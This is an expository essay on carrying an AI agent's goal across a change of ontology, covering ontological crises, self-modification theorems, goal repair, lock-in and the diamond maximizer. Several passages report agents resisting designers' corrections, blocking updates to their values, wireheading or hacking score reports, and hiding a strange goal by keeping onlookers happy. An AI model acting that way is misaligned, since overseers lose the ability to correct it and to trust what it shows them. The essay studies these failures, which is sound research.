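# Carrying a goal across a change of ontology, and why it is harder than keeping a goal stable

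## Two different problems: keeping a goal and carrying it over

An agent is a person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. To choose between actions, it needs a model of the world that predicts where each action leads, and a way of rating the outcomes. Its ontology is the set of states, objects and concepts it uses to model the world. Its utility function gives each state in the ontology a number, higher for states that are better for the goal. Decision theory and much of the theory of artificial intelligence describe agents this way and mostly take the ontology as given, but real agents revise their ontologies. An agent whose goal uses the old terms then has to restate the goal in the new ones, or somebody has to do it for the agent.

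A robot vacuum cleaner has all of these parts. Its map divides a flat into squares, each either clean or dirty. A state is one full description of the flat (this square clean, that one dirty, the robot beside the sofa), and the utility function counts the clean squares. If the robot drives into the kitchen and finds crumbs, it changes a belief, because it now thinks it is in a different state of the same model. If a software update replaces the squares with a three-dimensional model of surfaces, each with a measured amount of dust in grams per square metre, the robot's ontology changes. The utility function then has no squares to count, and it doesn't specify how much dust makes a surface dirty or whether the curtains matter.

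### Persistence and transport

"Keeping the goal the same" can mean two things for such a robot, and only one of them is easy to write down.

Goal persistence concerns a fixed set of states X. If U is the utility function today and U′ the utility function tomorrow, both from X to the real numbers, persistence asks that

U′(x) = U(x) for every x in X.

Decision theorists treat two utility functions as the same goal if they differ only by a positive scale factor or an added constant, since neither changes any choice the agent makes. Allowing for that, anyone who has both functions can find out whether the goal persisted by comparing them state by state.

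In goal transport, we have U on X and a new set of states Y, and we need a function V from Y to the real numbers that counts as the same goal. The equation above doesn't help, because U has no value at any state in Y. For example, if a model has three states and a goal marks each one good or bad, there are eight possible goals, and requiring persistence eliminates seven. If the new model has five states, there are 32 possible goals, and U alone eliminates none of them.

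The usual remedy is a translation map φ, which assigns each state in Y to a state in X or to a probability distribution over states in X. V(y) is then the utility of φ(y) under U, or the expected utility if φ(y) is a distribution. Choosing V then amounts to choosing φ, which U does not determine either.

The standard example of the problem comes from Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). De Blanc imagined an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep some region of space at a particular temperature. The goal is easy to state in classical physics, where temperature, and therefore the agent's utility, depends on the movement of atoms. Then the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and need not appear in the basic description.

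Suppose the agent stored its rule as a formula that takes the average kinetic energy of the atoms in the region, converts it to degrees in the classical way, and subtracts points for every degree away from the target. After the upgrade, the agent can compare this formula with a backup and find that nobody has altered it, so the goal passes the test for persistence. But the formula needs a list of atoms with definite velocities as its input, and the new model contains no such list.

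Quantum physics has a sound notion of temperature, but it gives the agent more than one way to translate its goal. The agent could keep the link to kinetic energy and use the quantum version of that quantity, or it could adopt the thermodynamic definition, in which temperature measures how a system's entropy changes as energy flows in. The two definitions agree for the air in a living room. They disagree for liquid helium, because helium atoms keep a good deal of kinetic energy however far they are cooled. When a thermometer in a flask of liquid helium reads one degree above absolute zero, the kinetic definition gives roughly ten. An agent told to hold the flask at one degree would already have reached its target under the thermodynamic definition, but would go on cooling forever under the kinetic one. Most physicists would choose the thermodynamic definition for good reasons, but those reasons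 come from physics and from what people use temperature for, not from the stored formula.

De Blanc also considered avoiding the difficulty by defining utility over the agent's percepts, the raw inputs from its sensors. The possible percept sequences stay the same when the agent's model changes, so a goal about percepts needs no translation. For example, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a universal agent, maximises the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc found this approach unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about the environment, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. A thermostat built to reach a certain reading could do so by warming its own sensor. Transport is therefore a problem for goals about the outside world, which are the goals builders usually have in mind.

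Keeping a goal is still not trivial, since an agent able to rewrite itself could rewrite its utility function, but there is a well-known reason to expect that it usually wouldn't. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) states the principle that a rational artificial general intelligence should change its utility function only if it expects to do better by its current one. It might expect this if, for example, other agents could see the change and would treat it better as a result. The principle works because the agent can use its current function to rate the consequences of adopting any proposed replacement. During a change of ontology, this is no longer straightforward. To rate a candidate V by the old U, the agent would have to forecast the results of adopting V in terms of X, and so rely on the model it has just given up as inaccurate.

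### Three occasions for carrying a goal over

The plainest case of having to carry a goal over is a change of ontology, in which the same agent, on the same machine, comes to model the world in different terms. *Ontology identification problem*, an article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the technical explanation website Arbital, points out that an agent is likely to find a more efficient way to represent familiar things well before it discovers what they are made of. The vacuum cleaner's update is a change of this kind, because the same dust is now represented differently.

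Moving a goal to a new substrate, meaning a new physical or computational medium, can be much easier than moving it to a new ontology. If the thermostat's program moves to another chip and keeps its ontology, each old state corresponds to exactly one new state, which behaves the same way and differs only in its label or its place in memory. The utility function can then be copied by relabelling its states, and one can check the result state by state, as with persistence. De Blanc similarly notes that if two models are isomorphic, meaning identical in structure once their labels are matched, there is no need to change models at all.

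Moving a goal to new hardware is plain copying only if the ontology survives the move. A cheaper chip that stores temperatures to the nearest half degree merges states that the old chip kept separate. New sensors cause more trouble. An infrared camera measures the surfaces of a room, while the old thermometer measured the air, so a model built around the camera will have different states. De Blanc assumes that the agent's sensor and motor signals never change, and leaves the problem of replaced sensors and motors to others.

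The remaining occasion arises when a later system, the successor, is meant to pursue the goal of an earlier one. The predecessor may have had no crisis, and its goal is well defined in its own ontology, but the successor may have learned a quite different one. An advantage is that the predecessor may still be available to answer questions. A drawback is one that de Blanc identified for human programmers, who are also predecessors when they give a goal to a learning machine. They can assign utilities by hand only in an ontology they understand. They typically understand the ontologies they design, but it is far from certain that they will understand one that a system has learned from experience.

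A predecessor with any goal has a motive to pass it on correctly. *Ontology, lost purposes, and instrumental goals*, a short sketch of an idea for controlling AI, describes an AI that must program a subagent to protect it. The sketch assumes that the AI would give the subagent decent "bridging laws", rules that connect old terms to new ones, in case the subagent's ontology changed. It is reasonable to guess that the AI would want to supply such laws, but it might not know how to write them.

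### The names of the problem

De Blanc's paper made "ontological crisis" the common name for what happens to an agent when its goal is no longer well defined in its new model. In the paper, de Blanc also proposed a method for building the translation map from the structure of the two models, but said the method was ad hoc and required too much computation for large ontologies.

Yudkowsky's article uses "ontology identification" for the wider task. An entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, describes this task as creating a preference framework that "optimizes the same external facts" while the agent modifies its representation of the world. The article's main case is an agent that should make diamonds and then discovers nuclear physics. Yudkowsky introduced the phrase "utility rebinding problem" for the narrower step of attaching the old goal's terms to items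 in the new model, and added that there were not yet "any candidate formulas for utility rebinding, period". De Blanc had already published a formula, but Yudkowsky's statement makes sense if a candidate has to give commonsense results for rich models of the world, which de Blanc never said the method could do.

The vocabulary spread from there. Rao Pärnpuu wrote a philosophy thesis on ontology identification at the University of Tartu, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016). In its December 2021 report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) called ontology identification a crucial sub-problem. The mathematician Stuart Armstrong prefers a broader term, "concept extrapolation". In an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he described a range that runs from a car in a new colour,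 which is trivially still a car, to changes of ontology. When those changes are extreme, he said, it can be really unclear what to do.

"Goal transport" is a convenient label for what the established terms in this literature have in common, but it is not itself an established term. Two recent bodies of work that come close to the idea use other words. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay, disputes one version of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any intelligence can have almost any goal. The essay uses the terms "ontology shifts" and "translation layer", the latter for what connects physical reality to a concept such as "paperclip". It grants that a machine devoted to paperclips might manage the translation, but argues that translating takes effort and that rivals without this burden may win. The essay doesn't measure that effort, so its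 argument gives a reason to expect a handicap but no estimate of its size.

The nearer match is "semantic transport", a term from David McFadzean's series of papers on what he calls Axionic Agency, published by his Axionic Agency Lab. An AI system wrote the study notes that summarise the papers, *Axionic Agency Research*, and the notes' index, *Axionic Papers*, refers readers to the Lab for the authoritative text. According to the notes, *The Transformation Space of Meaning* (McFadzean, 2025, with ChatGPT 5.2 as co-author) describes an agent by its ontology, its self-model and a semantic layer that links its internal symbols to claims about the world. Semantic transport is a map from the old semantic layer to the new one. It must send symbols to their refined counterparts where these exist, preserve the relations between meanings, and give no symbol a new meaning that makes a constraint empty.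 McFadzean explicitly excludes redefining a utility function, so the term covers the movement of meanings and is not interchangeable with goal transport.

### What the old goal leaves open

*Conditionalism & Goal Interpretation* (2025), a post from the same programme, concludes that goals cannot be stable at all. It contrasts a thermostat, whose target stays the same as the device improves, with an intelligent agent, whose goals apply to its own representations and so change in meaning as the representations change. The post argues that better science will not settle what the goals mean, because "prediction constrains what will happen, not what counts". Two agents could agree on every forecast about the flask of helium and still disagree about whether it had reached its target.

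The inference goes too far. According to the post, an agent could have stable goals if it had additional structure, such as an external anchor for the meaning of its terms, and the argument doesn't rule out good anchors. It supports the more modest conclusion that this structure has to come from somewhere other than the old goal and the new predictions.

It seems right to aim for a translation that still refers to the warmth of an actual room, since the agent arguably cared about that warmth and not about states in its model. LessWrong's phrase "the same external facts" expresses this aim. But the aim only partly tests whether a translation is correct, because the agent picked out those facts using the old ontology, and more than one item in the new ontology may fit everything it picked out. Both quantum readings of temperature, for example, fit the living room. The old goal rules out many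 translations, including any that would have the thermostat set the house on fire. It rules out far fewer in cases that the old model could not describe, and Arbital's article argues that settling those cases means deciding a question of value.

The claim to test is that carrying a goal over to a new ontology is harder than keeping it stable because the old goal doesn't give us a complete standard for judging translations of it. A general method that found the right translation from the old and new models alone, without further judgements about what matters, would be strong evidence against this claim.

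## Keeping a goal stable while its terms stay fixed

The argument that an agent will protect its own goal goes back to Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would guard its utility function against modification. The transcript of the accompanying talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of an agent that loves books and could be changed to want to burn them. The agent refuses the change if it can foresee that fewer books would survive. It doesn't need to value its goal for its own sake, because caring about books is enough reason to refuse.

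The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this tendency "goal-content integrity". *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) limits it to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. Any sensible agent will change its subgoals when it finds a better plan. Bostrom thought that for software that can copy itself or switch bodies, keeping the final goal mattered more than keeping any particular body running.

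Omohundro and Bostrom both listed exceptions. An agent may delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of storage and will probably never matter. It may also add a visible desire for revenge to deter others from harming it. Omohundro also mentioned a utility function that rewards the agent for having a different one, and Bostrom mentioned agents that want to become compassionate, or whose partners care about the agents' goals. In all these cases, the agent still judges the change by its current goal.

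A change of ontology is harder to fit into an account of goal stability. Bostrom addresses it in a footnote, where he cites de Blanc and notes that an agent might change how it represents its goal in order to transpose it into a new ontology. This description holds only if the old and new representations express the same goal.

### A theorem about agents that can rewrite themselves

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes Omohundro's argument. At each step, the agent picks an action from a finite set and receives a percept from another finite set. Its history is the list of actions and percepts so far. A utility function u gives every history a number between 0 and 1. The agent adds up these numbers over time, multiplying each by a discount factor γ, which is less than 1, once for each step of delay.

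Everitt and colleagues let the agent rewrite itself by giving every action two parts, one that does something in the world and one that chooses the utility function the agent will use from the next step on. The agent can make any available rewrite at any time. Real systems have less freedom, so a proof that this agent won't misuse its freedom is more reassuring.

Whether an agent misuses the ability to rewrite its utility function depends on how it calculates the value of a rewrite. One of the paper's examples is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it type a command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If γ is 0.9, a utility of 1 on every move is worth 10 in total. Suppose the agent expects to average 0.5 a move if it keeps playing properly, which is worth 5. After the rewrite, it would have no reason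 to play well and would average 0.1 a move by its old function, which is worth 1. The three types of agent that Everitt and colleagues defined use these figures differently.

| Type of agent | Judges future moves by | Expects future moves to come from | Value of leaving the function alone | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The function it will have by then | Either its present or its rewritten self | 5 | 10 |
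| Ignorant | Its current function | Its present self | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its current function | Its rewritten self | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its utility function. Everitt and colleagues proved that switching to a function that always returns 1 is optimal for every such agent, whatever its original goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent to rewriting its utility function because it overlooks how the change would affect its later actions, and it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its utility function unchanged.

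Their main theorem generalises this last case. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every history. Let π₁ be the policy a realistic agent starts with, chosen to be optimal by its first utility function u₁, and let π_t be the policy it has adopted by step t. Then for every history h that the agent actually reaches,

Q₁(h, π_t(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)),

where Q₁ is the total utility, by u₁, that the agent can expect after taking the given action. However often the agent has rewritten itself, its next action is as good by the original goal as the one its original policy would have picked.

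The proof goes step by step. Suppose the agent is acting optimally now and considers adopting a policy that would act worse after some possible percept. The agent gives every percept at least a small probability, so adopting that policy would lower its expected utility by u₁, and an agent that acts optimally will not make the switch. Its next policy must therefore be optimal too, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as replacing its code with a faster version that behaves the same way.

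Everitt and colleagues concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function. The ignorant agent fails the first condition, and the hedonistic agent fails the second. The theorem doesn't rule out a realistic chess agent hacking the program that reports the score, since that changes what the agent perceives and not its utility function. It also assumes the agent knows what each rewrite will do.

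### The domain that never changes

The condition that the current utility function judges the future is only meaningful if that function has a value for whatever the future contains. Everitt and colleagues guarantee this in their definitions. Every utility function the agent can have is of the type

u: (Ǎ × E)* → [0, 1],

where Ǎ is the set of actions in the world, E is the set of percepts, and the star stands for finite sequences of any length. Both sets stay the same throughout. Any history that a later version of the agent could produce is therefore a history that u₁ can score.

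Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner has only a bumper, so that E contains two percepts, "bump" and "no bump". If someone fits a camera, later histories will contain images. u₁ is undefined on these histories, so Q₁ is undefined too and the theorem no longer applies. To apply it again, someone would have to decide which old percept each image counts as, and the theorem doesn't determine that.

An agent's ontology often changes while its sensors stay the same, and if its goal is about percepts, the theorem still holds. But a goal about the outside world needs an extra step, in which the agent works out from its history what the world is like before scoring it. If the old model is built into that step, the theorem implies that the agent will protect the old model along with the goal, and de Blanc's agent would go on estimating temperature from a list of classical atoms that its new physics does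 not contain. If somebody rewrites the step to use the new model, they have to choose a translation, and a realistic agent would then protect that translation whether it was good or bad.

### Metagoals and shrinking changes

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has worked on the case that the theorem leaves out, in which a system upgrades itself in ways its earlier versions could not have foreseen. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, doubted that unchangeable code or external guardrails would restrain such a system for long, since the adaptable parts could find ways around the fixed ones. The paper proposes giving the system a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals may change. If G(t) stands for the system's goals at time t and d is a measure of the distance between two sets of goals, the simplest metagoal is to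 make sure that

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t−N))

for some c below 1. In other words, each change over a period of length N must be smaller than the one before by at least a fixed factor.

The idea comes from the contraction mapping theorem. A contraction is a rule that, applied to any two points, brings them closer together by at least a fixed factor. Applying it repeatedly leads to the same point from any start. Goertzel argued informally that a system with this metagoal would behave like a contraction on average and settle into a steady pattern, with small fluctuations because random events would keep disturbing its goals.

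The metagoal makes successive changes smaller, but it doesn't keep the goals close to where they began. If the first change has size 1 and c is 0.8, the later changes must be smaller than 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and so on, so all the changes add up to less than 5. The goals converge, but they may end up almost five times as far from the original goals as they were after the first change.

Satisfying the metagoal also doesn't guarantee the contraction that the theorem behind it requires. A system that hardly ever changes its goals can satisfy the metagoal whatever those goals are, so two such systems with different goals need not move closer together. Goertzel lists systems with several stable sets of goals among the ways the argument could fail, along with strong noise, rare catastrophes and a distance measure that misses something important.

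This method assumes a way to measure the distance between two goals. If each goal marks three states as good or bad, an obvious measure is the number of states on which two goals disagree. This works for any two of the eight possible goals, but it cannot compare one of them with a goal that marks a different set of five states. If goals are computer programs, one could measure how much their code differs, even across ontologies. But programs with opposite goals, such as rewarding clean squares and rewarding dirty squares, may differ by a single word.

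Goertzel considered letting the distance measure evolve, since a smarter system would presumably find better ways to compare goals. Each new measure must then stay close to the previous one, according to the previous one. To argue that this process settles down, Goertzel introduced a "super-metric", a fixed measure that covers goals, metagoals and distance measures together. The system never uses the super-metric, but the argument depends on it and so still assumes a shared space, which now includes the distance measures themselves. A later design for chatbots, *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026), also uses a contraction condition, to stop small disturbances from growing into large differences in behaviour. It too specifies its space of goals and moods from the start.

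### Goals that grow back

*Goals That Grow Back* (Goertzel, July 2026), a summary of a longer mathematical paper, extends the idea from changes that a system chooses to changes that merely happen to it. It distinguishes three ways of having a goal. A system has stored a goal if a sentence expressing it exists somewhere, such as in a chatbot's prompt. The goal is stable if the system's deliberate modifications are constrained not to drift away from it. The system possesses the goal if, after someone deletes the explicit statement, its ordinary processes rebuild a goal that works in roughly the same way and has real control over what the system does.

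Goertzel compared this to a person's honesty, which shows up in habits, memories and relationships and would probably survive the loss of any one of them. In the software Goertzel's group is building, each core value has its own region in a network of stored knowledge. The region holds a statement of the value, the memories from which the software learned it and the links through which it affects decisions. If the statement disappears, repair rules derive it again from the memories, and if the links break, the rules reconnect them.

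*Layered Mutability*, an April 2026 paper on self-modifying agents, provides a small piece of evidence that an agent can store a goal without possessing it. The experimenters changed an agent's description of itself and later restored the original text, but the agent's behaviour did not fully return to what it had been. Anyone who checked only the stored text would have concluded that nothing was wrong. The result is early, because the experiments used one family of models and a few handmade tasks.

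Goertzel described possession of a goal using a dial that shows how far the system is from having the goal securely. Ordinary operation must turn the dial down, and damage may turn it up only in proportion to its severity. When chosen changes, accidental damage and repair happen together, the outcome depends on whether repair turns the dial down more than the next round of change and damage turns it up.

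Some simple arithmetic shows how this works. Suppose that repair leaves 0.8 of the distance from the goal, and that each round of change and damage then adds 0.1. If xₙ is the distance just after round n,

xₙ₊₁ = 0.8 · xₙ + 0.1.

If an agent starts at its goal, its distance from the goal grows to 0.1, then 0.18, then 0.244. The increases get smaller, and the distance settles at 0.5, where x = 0.8x + 0.1. At that point, repair reduces the distance to 0.4 and the next round returns it to 0.5. If an agent starts at a distance of 2, the distance falls until it also settles at 0.5. Without repair, the distance could reach 100 after a thousand rounds.

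The rate of repair also determines how large the changes can be. If the agent waits for two periods of repair between changes, 0.64 of the distance remains, so each change could add 0.18 and the distance would still settle at 0.5. This is why Goertzel treats the speed of self-modification as a matter of scheduling. But suppose each change adds 0.1 and repair can remove at most 0.08 per round, however large the distance is. The distance then grows by 0.02 each round, which is too little to look alarming, but it reaches 1 after fifty rounds and keeps growing.

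In Goertzel's account, a system needs a gate that checks deliberate changes as well as a way to repair its goal, because one approved change that is too large could destroy everything the goal might regrow from. The gate alone does not prevent forgetting and corruption, so without repair the values are gradually lost. This is still mostly theory. When the essay appeared, Goertzel's group had not yet measured how much damage any value in its systems could take, but it planned to do so by damaging copies and timing their recovery.

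The calculation assumes that 0.5 and 0.1 are distances on one scale, and repair assumes that the parts it reconnects still exist. After the vacuum cleaner's update, its goal would still have links to squares, but the new model would contain only surfaces. A dial that counts broken links would show severe damage, and the repair rules would try to reattach the links to squares that are no longer in the model. Goertzel recognised this problem. Whenever a value depends on a part of the system whose structure changes, somebody has to supply a map from the old structure to the new one, as programmers do when they reorganise a database. The repair rules can use such a map but don't produce it.

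### Copying without errors

Computers are already extremely good at preserving just the statement of a goal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to preserve detailed values without loss and to run institutions that pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Part of their case is digital error correction, which in its simplest form means keeping several copies and using the majority version when they differ.

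Suppose a goal takes up a billion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any year. A single copy picks up about a thousand errors in its first year. With three copies and a yearly majority vote, an error gets through about once in 330 years, because two copies have to fail at the same bit in the same year. With five copies, this falls to once in 100 million years, and with seven, to once in about 29 trillion. More efficient codes get similar protection with much less storage. Engineers can also protect a running program by repeating each part of the computation on different hardware and passing on the most common answer.

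The method needs data in discrete units, such as bits, and errors that are mostly independent. A fire in a data centre causes errors that are not independent, because it destroys every copy in the building at once. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose spreading copies around the world and replacing each one that is lost, so that only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could remove them all.

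Copying also requires a reference to compare the copy with, bit by bit. That is a much weaker requirement than Goertzel's, since a computer can compare two files without interpreting them. But for the same reason, the check can't evaluate a translation. When somebody restates a goal in new terms, the new file should differ from the old one, and the number of differing bits doesn't show whether the translation is good. If nobody restates it, the file can stay intact while the concepts it refers to change. Finnveden and colleagues wrote that error correction does not protect against changes that come from processing data correctly. They described shifts in the meaning of an AI system's concepts as an especially difficult case, related to de Blanc's ontological crises.

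They suggested further safeguards against drift. An institution could regularly reset its AI systems to an earlier, well-tested state, have systems that have learned little supervise those that have learned a lot, and refer hard cases to a preserved original mind. A system that is regularly reset can't do every job, because it keeps forgetting what it has learned.

### Damage or warranted revision

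These methods all favor the present goal or its recent past, which is a problem if the goal ought to change. A reader commenting on Goertzel's essay objected that the dial measures movement away from the current goal but not whether that movement is damage or a justified revision. A system that deeply possesses a value might therefore treat a correction as damage and restore the old goal. Goertzel's gate does not solve this, because it compares the size of a change with the system's capacity for repair and doesn't evaluate the reasons for the change.

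Goertzel writes in the essay of planning at 18 never to have children, for the sake of a research career, and later mentions having five children and a grandchild. If the plan had been a possessed goal in the technical sense, with efficient repair, it would have recovered each time experience weakened it. Goertzel told the story to show that goals will and should change, and objected only to changes that are accidental or poorly thought out. That position is reasonable, but it requires a way to tell good reasons for change from bad ones, and the arithmetic of repair doesn't include one.

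The realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues have the same difficulty, which they listed among the drawbacks of their result. If the designers got u₁ wrong, the agent will resist their attempts to fix it. An agent built to learn its values over time would prefer to rewrite itself to stop learning. Armstrong observed in *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) that most values would lead an agent to prevent any further update to them. An agent that learns its values while it acts has many opportunities to interfere with the learning.

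One possible answer is to separate keeping a goal from revising it. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), a paper on the design of AI agents, proposes an inner loop that corrects everyday deviations and an outer loop that reconsiders the goal when those corrections keep failing. The outer loop may reformulate the goal, split it into subgoals or ask a human. According to the paper, merging the two loops makes an agent either too rigid or prone to drift. The separation seems sensible, and it at least allows for revision. But repeated failure could mean either that the goal no longer fits the world or that the agent has suffered damage it can't repair, and these call for opposite responses. Asking a human is probably the best of the three options because a human can judge which has happened.

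Finnveden and colleagues faced the same question on a larger scale. When an AI system learns new facts and judges differently, they had to distinguish drift from a proper response to new information. They concluded that the distinction depends on the goal, but proposed some warning signs, such as a verdict that changes with the order in which the system receives the arguments. For an institution that feared drift above all, they described a more drastic option, halting philosophical and technological progress so that its values never had to apply to an unfamiliar situation. That might well keep the goal stable for a very long time, but only by preventing the discoveries that would make a translation necessary.

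## Recognising that the goal's terms no longer fit

A learning agent constantly changes its beliefs, and most of these changes leave its goal intact. Before anyone can translate the goal, someone has to notice that a change has left it undefined. De Blanc's distinction between two kinds of uncertainty helps here. An agent can be unsure which state of its model the world is in, or unsure whether the model is correct.

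When the robot vacuum cleaner finds crumbs, its probabilities for the states in X change from P to P′, but it can still calculate its expected utility by summing P′(x)·U(x) over every x in X. After a change of ontology replaces X with Y, it needs utilities for the states in Y, which U doesn't supply.

De Blanc suggested that we might drop the distinction between a change of ontology and a change of belief. The agent could have a single large model, containing squares, surfaces and much else, with utilities for only some of its states, and it would have to generalise to the rest. Every discovery would then be a change of belief, and the important quantity would be m, the probability the agent gives to states without a utility. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and m is 0.02, the missing values can change an action's expected utility by at most 0.02, so the agent can usually keep using its old goal.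 If m is 0.9, the old goal gives very little guidance.

This only works if the agent can tell which utilities are missing. In practice, a utility function is code, and code often returns a number for inputs its programmer never considered. A function that counts objects labelled "clean square" will return 0 for the new model of surfaces, just as it would for a filthy flat. The agent gets no error message, so noticing the problem requires knowing what the number was supposed to measure.

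### What happens to the old concept

How much work a translation takes depends on what has become of the concept in the goal.

| What happens to the concept | Example | What the translator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| It gets a new name | A program that labelled carbon atoms 6 now labels them 12 | Update the label |
| It turns out to have parts | A carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons | Rewrite the definition in terms of the parts |
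| It splits | A journey takes longer by clocks on Earth than by the traveller's clock | Choose one version or weigh them against each other |
| It meets new cases | "Pets" might come to include cows | Decide whether the new cases count |
| It has no counterpart | Physicists stop believing in the ether, which was supposed to carry light | Find a substitute or drop that part of the goal |

*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, by Herd, Read and colleagues, distinguishes "motivation drift" from "representation drift". A person who learns to like mushrooms has changed a preference, which is motivation drift. In the paper's cow example, a person decides that cows are pets and so should have the same protection as other pets. The person's preference is the same but now applies to more animals, which is representation drift.

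One discovery can change a concept in several of these ways. For example, once we know that atoms have parts, we can distinguish between isotopes of carbon, and a goal about carbon doesn't specify whether they all count.

Armstrong (2011), in *AI ontology crises*, assumed that a translation such as de Blanc's had failed and sorted the possible outcomes by how they affect the agent's behaviour. In one example, an agent that wants to maximise pleasure over time learns about relativity. Armstrong thought it might accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light, or forbid them to move. Either could make sense, because the time a traveller experiences differs from the time on Earth's clocks. A person with 80 years to live who travels at 99.5% of the speed of light will be alive for about 800 years by Earth's clocks. But if the agent counts the years that people experience during this century,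 the same speed reduces a hundred years of pleasure to ten.

Armstrong thought an agent was very unlikely to find its new world incomprehensible, since its own observations and deductions would normally have caused the change of ontology. If the change scrambled the utility function so badly that no action could affect it, Armstrong expected the agent to do nothing and considered the danger low. A scrambled function that the agent could still influence would be very dangerous, although people might notice such a bizarre goal. The worst case was the old goal with a lot of noise added, because it would look enough like the original to escape notice. If there were only a little noise, some safety precautions might survive.

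Armstrong's outcomes don't correspond to the rows of the table. Even just renaming something can scramble a goal if nobody updates the label. If the program now uses 6 for iron, an agent that still counts objects of type 6 will start making iron. The table helps with choosing a repair, and Armstrong's typology helps with judging how urgent the repair is and whether anyone will notice that it's needed.

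One commenter on Armstrong's post doubted that a bizarre goal would be easier to spot, because an agent about as clever as a person would see the advantage of keeping onlookers happy, whatever it wanted. The commenter also doubted that an agent with very little influence over its utility would do nothing, since it might act for the sake of unlikely worlds where it had more influence.

### The diamond maximizer

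Yudkowsky's main example on Arbital, the diamond maximizer, is an agent of that kind, with the task of turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. He chose diamond because it has a crisp definition (carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms), and he allowed the agent unlimited computing power, so we can't blame a failure on a vague goal or a slow computer.

Hutter's AIXI, which would be a natural starting point, considers every computer program that might predict its inputs. A program that correctly predicts the picture from a webcam may well contain a model of every atom in the room, but nobody knows what format that model uses, so there is no general way to find the diamonds in it.

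Yudkowsky therefore considered a variant, AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses are all simulated universes made of classical atoms, roughly as physicists imagined them in 1900. Each universe contains an indestructible computer that runs the agent, and the agent knows how simulated light becomes webcam data. Its utility function is easy to write:

U(w) = the number of type-6 atoms in universe w that have exactly four bonds, all to other type-6 atoms.

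Suppose AIXI-atomic runs in our universe and sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. It cannot conclude that atoms have nuclei, because none of its hypotheses include nuclei. It assigns a probability of zero to any universe outside its hypotheses, and under Bayes' rule that probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. The experiments can only make some universes of classical atoms more likely than others.

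The simplest universe of this kind that fits the results contains an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. This hypothesis predicts the experiments as well as quantum physics does, so the agent accepts it, even though it looks silly to us.

If somebody holds a diamond ring up to the webcam, the agent sees the ring as a pattern in the giant computer's memory. U counts only the atoms that make up the computer and whatever surrounds it, so the ring adds nothing. The agent will try to increase the amount of diamond in this outer universe, and it is hard to guess what it would do to achieve that.

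Yudkowsky noted that an agent that does believe in quantum physics could behave in exactly the same way. Suppose it gives quantum universes a probability of 0.999999 and the giant atomic computer the remaining one in a million, and its utility function returns the same number c for every quantum universe. The expected utility of an action a is then

0.999999 · c + 0.000001 · E(U | a, atomic universe).

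The first term is the same for every action, so only the second affects the agent's choice. One action might make a thousand tonnes of diamond if quantum physics is true. Another might have a tiny chance of persuading whoever runs the giant computer to make a single diamond. The agent will choose the second action if the first would produce no diamond in the outer universe. It knows that it is almost certainly in a quantum universe, but it bases its choice entirely on the improbable alternative. AIXI-atomic drops the first term and ranks the actions the same way.

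The stored goal, U, is the same function as on the first day, and it still has a value in every universe the agent considers. But the goal the agent's builders intended, to make actual diamonds, no longer influences anything the agent does. Writing U in terms of quantum fields would fix this failure, but physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century and may yet find something more fundamental.

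### An agent that never has a crisis

The commenter who questioned Armstrong's danger ratings also objected to the idea of an ontological crisis, arguing that if designers write an agent's beliefs and goal in one ontology, the agent can never abandon that ontology. It will either become more and more confused or find a way to describe its observations in the old terms, and its utility function will continue to apply either way. De Blanc's agent, by contrast, explicitly moves from one ontology to another.

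The objection is right about what happens inside the agent. The diamond maximizer AIXI-atomic, for example, has no crisis because it describes nuclear physics as the output of a computer made of atoms. The commenter accepted that the designers' utility function might no longer match reality as they intended, which is the failure in the diamond case. A crisis would be better for the people who rely on the agent, because somebody can at least see that the utility function is undefined, as with de Blanc's agent.

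Testing AIXI-atomic's predictions wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the predictions are excellent. Somebody would have to read its hypotheses and find that the best one consists mostly of a simulation of different physics. That would be a good reason to suspect that the simulated physics is the better ontology and that the goal should refer to it. But this check requires a model that people can read, and someone willing to consider hypotheses that the agent can't.

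The commenter also thought it unrealistic that designers would write an AI's beliefs and goal in a shared ontology. A more realistic system would have to apply its values to unfamiliar situations long before any crisis, and if it did that well, it would probably keep doing so. This is a fair point for systems that learn their concepts from many examples. But success in earlier cases is weaker evidence if those cases all fit the old ontology. For example, AIXI-atomic could count diamonds correctly in every test its builders devised before the nuclear evidence arrived.

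### Sense data and frozen ontologies

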